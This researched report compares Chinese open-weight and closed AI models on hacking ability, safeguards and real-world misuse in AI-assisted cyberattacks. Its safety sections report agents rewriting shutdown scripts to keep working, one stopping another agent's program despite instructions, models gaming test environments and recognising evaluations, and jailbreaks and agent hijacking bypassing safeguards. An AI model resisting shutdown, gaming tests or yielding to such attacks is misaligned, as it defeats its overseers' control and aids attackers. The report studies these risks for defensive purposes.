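| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. There are 41 such flaws. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to the most serious, "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any code they like on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 therefore scored 32% without once reaching the last stage. (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average of 76%.)

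Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. An attacker can compensate for a low success rate by trying again. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Retrying is harder on a real network because a failed attempt may alert someone. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

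Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing attack code or attacking the simulated network. The testers had switched off the provider-side safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. The comparison therefore measures the models' capabilities and understates the practical difference for someone who wants to misuse one.

CAISI also combines results from several tests into one scale of hacking ability. On this scale, a model that is 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the weaker model solves a task half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 1, which means it succeeds in 10 cases out of 11, or about 91% of the time. For a difference of *d* points, the odds are multiplied by 10 to the power *d*/400, so 200 points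 would raise the same 50% to about 76%. The effect on the success rate depends on where it starts. On a task that the weaker model solves 1% of the time, a lead of 400 points gives the stronger one only about 9%. (The Decoder described the 400 points as a tenfold rise in probability, which would be impossible from a starting point of 50%.)

Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the others'. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its position from ExploitBench alone.

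### Hacking, mathematics and general ability

Chinese open models have tended to lag further in hacking than in science or mathematics. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, shows this well because it compared the same models across several subjects. GPT-5 was three months old at the time and Claude Opus 4 less than six. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

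| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known flaws) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking appeared to have caught up with the strongest closed models in mathematics, but on Cybench it was far behind GPT-5 and also behind OpenAI's gpt-oss, which scored 49.5. CAISI still judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. CAISI later thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well below the strongest closed American models.

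Epoch AI estimated an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026, which its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Mozilla's 2026 report also put the lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed over roughly the same time as Epoch AI's estimates. These findings don't contradict each other, because Epoch AI and AISI measure different things in different ways and a one-month change is small. But the claim that the gap is closing applies to hacking and doesn't hold for every ability.

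Epoch AI found a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open models' level, and by that measure the open models looked close. But they were most of a year's progress behind in ability, because the best closed models improve in jumps and had just improved sharply.

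Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent estimates for particular skills. In the September 2026 estimate, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its combined hacking scale, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

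Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models look better on benchmarks than they are in use. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 scored very well on the usual benchmarks but was brittle in a way that made him suspect Moonshot had tuned it to them. He also took the larger lag on AISI's range as a sign that these models generalise less well. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and Clark's view is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the larger lag on private tests.

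### The frontier in December 2026

The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. AISI takes Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access, to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that it had "broadly held".

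The institute had meanwhile built new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These are far too few runs to show that Kimi is better, but the results make a large lead for Mythos 5 unlikely. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it.

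Neither model could break into AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route in that its designers left deliberately, so a model has to find one they didn't plan.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a cyber test, without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically took 43 hours and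 cost $429. Both models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before on its ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest closed models in July, failed every time.

A member of the public with an ordinary account couldn't expect to repeat this result against a real company. In the test, OpenAI's safeguards were off and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. But Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 also faced a range without active defenders and did not get through, so the missing defenders can't explain the difference between the models.

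GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that on challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite". Kimi K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That score overstates its ability. On a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The original test is also useless for measuring the gap from now on, since no later closed model can score above 100%.

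### Time to prepare

AISI measures the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, its provider can monitor who uses it, and defenders with access can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They need to do as much of this work as possible before an open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, because attackers can then use that model without being monitored.

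OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match it between about March and June 2027. According to Martin, the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably catch up with the best closed models of late 2026 sometime in 2027.

A lag measured on past models isn't guaranteed to hold for future ones. In July, AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. By December one open model had reached the level of Mythos 5, so the old lag was a fairly good guide in that case. It may be a worse guide for Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded by doing things earlier models had not done. The lag could also shrink suddenly if a closed developer published its weights or someone stole them.

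Defenders also have less time than the lag suggests. They can start only when they get access to the closed model, and companies such as Anthropic limit who can use their best hacking models. A hospital or a small water company may never get access, and may take months to install fixes that others have made. In the meantime, some attackers will get past the closed provider's safeguards.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because the fix shows where the flaw was and a capable model can work backwards from it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Preparation therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach users as well as how quickly defenders find the flaws.

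The months of lag still give defenders some useful time. If they find and properly repair a flaw in January, someone who downloads a better model in May cannot exploit it.

### Why they stay so close

American officials attribute the Chinese models' progress mainly to distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable.

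In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly answered that distillation is a standard technique. That is true, and distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from it. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three are anonymous, and both sides have an interest in their answer.

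Kimi K3's uneven results are some indirect evidence that its developer copied Claude's answers. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect plenty about programming and general knowledge but little about writing attacks. It would end up with a model like Kimi K3, strong on general benchmarks and weak on ExploitBench. However, a company that simply put more effort into programming and mathematics than into hacking would get the same result. Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss also did much better in mathematics than in hacking.

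Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by distillation alone. Three months after K3, this further-trained version of it matched Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks. If Anthropic's filters work, Moonshot can't have got much of that skill by copying Claude's answers about hacking. It might have copied general skills that also help in an attack, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, or trained the model on hacking or long tasks itself. The published tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. They also don't include an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro, so it may still be well behind at writing difficult attack code.

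Computing power limits what the Chinese companies can do, but less than the size of American budgets suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models' scores on Epoch AI's index differ by less than two points. With better designs and training methods, many of them public, developers can reach any given level of ability with less computing a few months later. Distillation can also reduce the computing needed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from Moonshot's own research.

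Access to good chips still seems to matter a great deal. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover. According to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

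The most likely explanation is a mix of distillation and the developers' own research, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. The proportions will affect whether the lag shrinks or grows. A developer that relies mainly on distillation has to wait for a closed model to copy, so it will struggle to overtake, and it will fall back if American companies block the copying. One that relies mainly on its own research can keep going without closed models to copy, as long as it has the chips.

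## How well do their safeguards hold up in tests?

Chinese open-weight models refuse most openly malicious requests, but they often help when a dangerous request looks like ordinary technical work. Attackers can also overcome many of their refusals by repeatedly rewording the request. DeepSeek's safeguards improved during 2026 but still fail often under attack. Testers have also got past the safeguards of closed models, although the best of those safeguards take much more effort to beat, and providers can repair them afterwards.

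Most of these tests use a model as its developer released it. People who have the weights can train the refusals away, so the results apply only to the unmodified model. For this reason, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The first tests of DeepSeek

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that the model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, several other leading models also did badly, but none failed on every prompt.

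CAISI ran a broader test in September 2025. When it used a common jailbreak on an updated R1, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions.

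DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, did no better against jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked it for the American research group FAR.AI, asking for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks that needed little skill got past the safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in each area. One jailbreak, already public from its use on the model's predecessor, worked on V4 Pro unchanged. It also worked through an API, where a provider can add a filter against a known attack.

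### Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, based in Beijing, for a much more thorough test of a later version, the V4 Pro launched on 13 August. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, publishing *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in late November. DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and had no veto over them. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome.

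These terms protect the testers' independence reasonably well. However, Concordia wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, a rival of DeepSeek whose GLM-5.3 is one of the models in the comparison. This tie matters little for the results about DeepSeek alone, but it is relevant when Concordia ranks one company's model against another's.

The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model could do, thirteen how it tended to behave, and seven how well it resisted attack. The evaluations covered five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Concordia compared the August version with the April one, with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

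The testers reached the model through an API and could not examine its internal workings. They tested it with and without guardrails, meaning extra protections around the model. Anyone who self-hosts V4 Pro runs it without guardrails unless they add their own. The testers also checked whether the model might have seen the test questions in training, and they read the logs for refusals, because a refusal can look like inability. The logs showed that the model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited a weakness in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

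In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a full attack on a live target on its own. According to Le Monde Informatique, it had particular trouble with complex attacks that take many steps over a long period. In biology, it outscored human experts on some tests and could help with practical laboratory problems and interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but this does not establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. It also showed extensive knowledge of chemistry, though other models did better on the hardest reasoning and on knowledge of hazardous compounds.

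The model's safeguards did much worse than its moderate abilities might suggest. When testers used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes tactics in response to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the area.

Guardrails raised resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain is less than half the smallest fall, so guardrails do not solve the problem everywhere. V4 Pro with guardrails was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia AI tested, but it broke safety rules much more often when the guardrails were absent. Companies that run V4 Pro themselves therefore have to supply much of its protection.

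The August version was also considerably safer than the April one that FAR.AI had attacked. For example, it was much less willing to persuade people on harmful topics, although it still did worse on this than the other models. It was also less skilled at covert manipulation, and its attempts were easier to spot. The FAR.AI and Concordia figures don't show how large the overall improvement was, because FAR.AI counted successful attacks while Concordia measured changes in a safety score.

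Concordia stresses that a model with weaker dangerous abilities isn't necessarily less risky to deploy. A jailbroken V4 Pro gives an attacker less help than a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol would, but V4 Pro is easier to jailbreak, and when it runs on a private server, nobody else monitors its use. Weak safeguards would matter more in a successor that could complete an attack by itself.

### Agents that resist shutdown

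Some of the tests looked at what a model does on its own initiative, without anyone trying to misuse it. In a typical shutdown test, an agent works on a task on a computer that also holds a script (a short program) for switching the agent off. The tester checks whether the agent alters the script so that it can keep working. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote such scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

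Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had found much the same thing a month earlier in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun's 34 evaluations tested whether an agent would go beyond its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

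The 40% and 39% figures are probably this close partly by coincidence, since the two groups tested different models in different ways. The drop to 2% suggests that the model had no strong drive to keep itself running, because one sentence of instructions would hardly have overcome such a drive. Fangcun's researchers attributed the behaviour to the model's "drive to finish the job". They saw a similar fault in a longer task, where the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory even though it had been told not to interfere.

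An operator can therefore prevent most of this behaviour, at least in this test, by adding an instruction, but many operators probably don't know that the instruction is necessary. Fangcun said the model was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after its release, when it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens.

V4 Pro's other results in this area were more reassuring. Concordia AI found that it had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone.

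### Models that recognise a test

Both groups warn that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models' awareness of evaluations had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

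Concordia saw this frequently in two well-known tests, the shutdown test and Agentic-Misalignment, which examines whether an agent will harm the organisation it works for. The figures of 40% and 12% are therefore less certain than they look, and the error could go either way. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the true rate higher. It may also treat the test as a puzzle with no consequences and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in a real company's system.

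This doubt applies less to the results on jailbreaks. If a model writes out dangerous instructions because it thinks the request is part of an exercise, the person who asked still has the instructions. A refusal is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned to recognise the standard test questions may refuse them and then answer a real criminal who words the request differently.

### Why two tests of GLM-5.2 disagree

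The French nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The model did not refuse a single task, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

CAISI got a more mixed result. It sent 30 malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, each worded to make its harmful or unauthorised purpose plain, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

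Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-writing tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench. It could send up to 300 messages per task and never objected. These tasks are as useful to an attacker as many of the 30 requests, but they read like a security researcher's normal work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later behaved the same way when UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement between SaferAI and CAISI. It also means GLM-5.2's refusals protect mainly against people who say what they are planning.

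In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but many more than the American ones, and its answers contained more of the requested detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a long reply full of mistakes could have counted as a safeguard failure.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers without additional filters, as a self-hosting user would. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their providers' filters. The comparison is realistic for somebody deciding which model to misuse. It doesn't show whether Z.ai is worse than Anthropic at training a model to refuse, because the American results reflect both the models' refusals and the filters. GLM-5.2 might also have done better on Z.ai's service. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

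GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking. CAISI set up a simulated office in which agents handled emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. For each model, it chose the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. (This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.)

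Hijacking resistance is more useful than refusals in an open-weight model because it protects whoever runs the model. A criminal has a reason to remove a model's refusals, but a company that uses an agent to read its email would want to keep the agent hard to hijack.

### Closed models also fail

UK AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 models released up to October 2025. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI has since found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

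Closed models differ greatly in how hard their safeguards are to break. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, the more resistant one took an expert 40 times as much effort to break. At that ratio, an attack that takes 15 minutes on one model would take ten hours on the other. The extra work would put off many amateurs, but not a patient group with money.

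The effort needed to jailbreak a model offers more protection on a closed service, where ten hours of failed attempts show up in the provider's logs and may get the attacker's account banned. Someone with a downloaded model can try thousands of variations unobserved.

A provider can repair a jailbroken closed model, but it doesn't always do so promptly. For example, nobody had fixed the old jailbreak that still worked on V4 Pro through an API. A company that leaves its filters off, or doesn't follow published research on its models, gives up much of the advantage of keeping control.

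Strong safeguards can also block legitimate work. If Claude Opus 4.7 refuses too often for SaferAI to complete a hacking test, it may also refuse a hospital's security staff who want to test their own network. A lower refusal rate is therefore not always a fault. GLM-5.2's result is a problem because the model accepted everything, including tasks that a provider might want to restrict to customers it has vetted.

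### Chinese and American open-weight models compared

Few public tests run the same attacks on both Chinese and American open-weight models. CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 with other Chinese open-weight models and with closed American ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of publishing its weights.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers two Chinese open-weight models and an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent.sh. The testers first ran public benchmarks on refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking, protection of confidential data and faithfulness to source documents. They then had an AI agent look for further weaknesses in the same five areas. The agent devised attacks, tried them, and changed its approach when they failed.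 An attack counted as a success only if it worked again on a second run and passed a check for false alarms.

| Model | Weights | Public benchmarks, out of 100 | Successful attacks by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, American | 95 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open, Chinese | 94 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open, American | 94 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open, Chinese | 79 | 40 of 63 |

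The agent's attacks succeeded 42% of the time on Kimi and 63% on DeepSeek, both Chinese models, compared with 49% on the American open-weight model Nemotron and 10% on Claude. With only about 60 attacks on each model, chance could easily explain the difference between Kimi and Nemotron, and DeepSeek's poorer result is only suggestive. Claude's rate is too far below the others to be explained by chance. On this evidence, DeepSeek's safeguards may be unusually weak, but Chinese open-weight models as a group are not clearly worse than Nemotron.

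The agent chose its own attacks, so another run would give different numbers, and a minor lapse counted as much as a serious one. The study also counted it as a failure when dangerous or confidential material appeared in a model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer. In several of the open-weight models' failures, the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted, but the final answer was a proper refusal. Public benchmarks usually grade only the answer, which helps explain why Kimi and Nemotron looked almost as safe as Claude on them. Counting the reasoning is fair for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can read all of its reasoning.

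The agent that found these weaknesses ran on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The model was good enough to direct attacks on other models' safeguards, including the six attacks that worked on Claude.

Ubicloud suggests that Claude did better mainly because Anthropic runs it with other protections, whereas the testers accessed the open-weight models with few or none. The study did not test this explanation, but Concordia's results support it, since guardrails made V4 Pro considerably harder to attack. Researchers could check it by attacking Claude with its outer filters switched off. CAISI had access to American models without such filters, but used that access to measure their capabilities and left the filters on when it tested their safeguards.

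## Have these models been used to do harm?

Yes, hackers have used them. In the autumn of 2026, criminals and suspected state groups used AI agents to attack banks, ministries and companies, and investigators found that some of the attackers had used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's. In at least two of those campaigns, the attackers also used Anthropic's Claude Code, a closed American product. The published findings don't establish that any of the attackers ran a model on their own hardware, so it is unclear how much the release of the weights helped them. There appears to be no public case of anyone using one of these models to make a biological or chemical weapon.

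Tests are a poor guide to what people do with a model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro takes over a simulated network, the testers have supplied the harness and the target, and nobody is defending the network. A real crime needs someone who wants to commit it and can profit from it. But many real victims' networks are easier to break into than a simulated one, so attackers can do a lot of damage with models that score badly.

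### The autumn attacks

Many of the attacks relied on a harness called ARTEX. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone try to break into its systems to find weak points. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer who has denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

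ARTEX is an autonomous penetration testing framework. The user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn the goal into commands, scan the target and try to get in. ARTEX has no model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, explains that users can connect it to the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi, or to the American models Claude, GPT or Grok. Some intruders who used ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

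Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but their spread after the takedown shows that a popular harness is as hard to recall as a set of weights.

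On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It named ARTEX as the main framework, along with five others. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining such frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a provider's model without permission. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

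The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Yet it described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent because the frameworks improve how the work gets done. An agent searches exhaustively, adjusts at once when something fails, and costs little to run. It can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) uses a stronger phrase, "new paradigm", but also in reference to the attacks' speed.

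The NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be quieter.

The FBI widened its warning on 5 December. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, and calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift. ("Super intelligence" is the term American agencies now use for AI.) The FBI did not name the victims or the people responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Its technical description explains how to recognise an attacking agent but does not identify the model behind it. The warning is therefore good evidence that automated attacks have spread, but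 it adds little about the role of open-weight models.

Companies that sell security products have reported the same trend in stronger terms. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), published on 23 November, described "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents over about three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for the cloud security company Wiz, which gains customers when such attacks worry people, but the British and American agencies, which have no such interest, describe a similar rise.

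The FBI's November alert came out during a run of outages that hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic, and some people connected the two. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX.

### The European Commission

The best-known victim is the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. The incident disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Some of this disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several services offline as a precaution. The Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly.

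A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but did not say which. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for the EU institutions, had linked the attack to ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Neither the Commission nor the official is reported to have named a model. Since ARTEX works with almost any model, the attack can't count as a case of harm by a Chinese one.

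The same is true of the attack on ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft attributed it to Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX, and the FBI says it gave the attackers a way into more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Since the group and the harness's developer are both Chinese, the model may well have been Chinese too, but that is a guess.

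### Attacks in which investigators named a Chinese model

Investigators can rarely tell from a victim's records which model an attacker used. The records may show bursts of very fast requests, or the word "artex" in the label a program sends to identify itself, but the model runs elsewhere and only sends instructions to the harness. To identify the model, investigators usually need something from the attacker's side, such as a settings file or a transcript of the agent's work. They got this in some cases because the attackers had been careless.

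The first prominent case was in South Korea. Between late September and early October, someone broke into several financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, an American security company, describes in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) how it identified infrastructure connected with the campaign. The company's analysts also examined saved sessions from AI coding tools, which contained a suspect's personal details, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

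The suspect in the South Korean bank hacks appears to have used several models. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names ARTEX and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 among its keywords, but this doesn't show what each model contributed. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm that the person whose details it found was the attacker.

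The most detailed evidence concerns a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and connects with China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group's ARTEX AI agents used DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from the group's ARTEX server, which was intermittently exposed to the internet. The group targeted more than 200 organisations. A single server attacked targets in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a probable intrusion at a third country's. It said the group had also broken into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

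Neither CrowdStrike nor the press report that Bot Mutiny summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim. Still, transcripts are good evidence of which model the attacker used, because an attacker has little reason to fake private records. They are weaker evidence of who the attacker was, and an agent's account of its own success may be wrong.

The security company Deepwatch describes a third campaign, against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers used DeepSeek's V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Deepwatch reports high confidence that the operators were suspected Chinese state hackers, but that confidence doesn't necessarily extend to which models they used.

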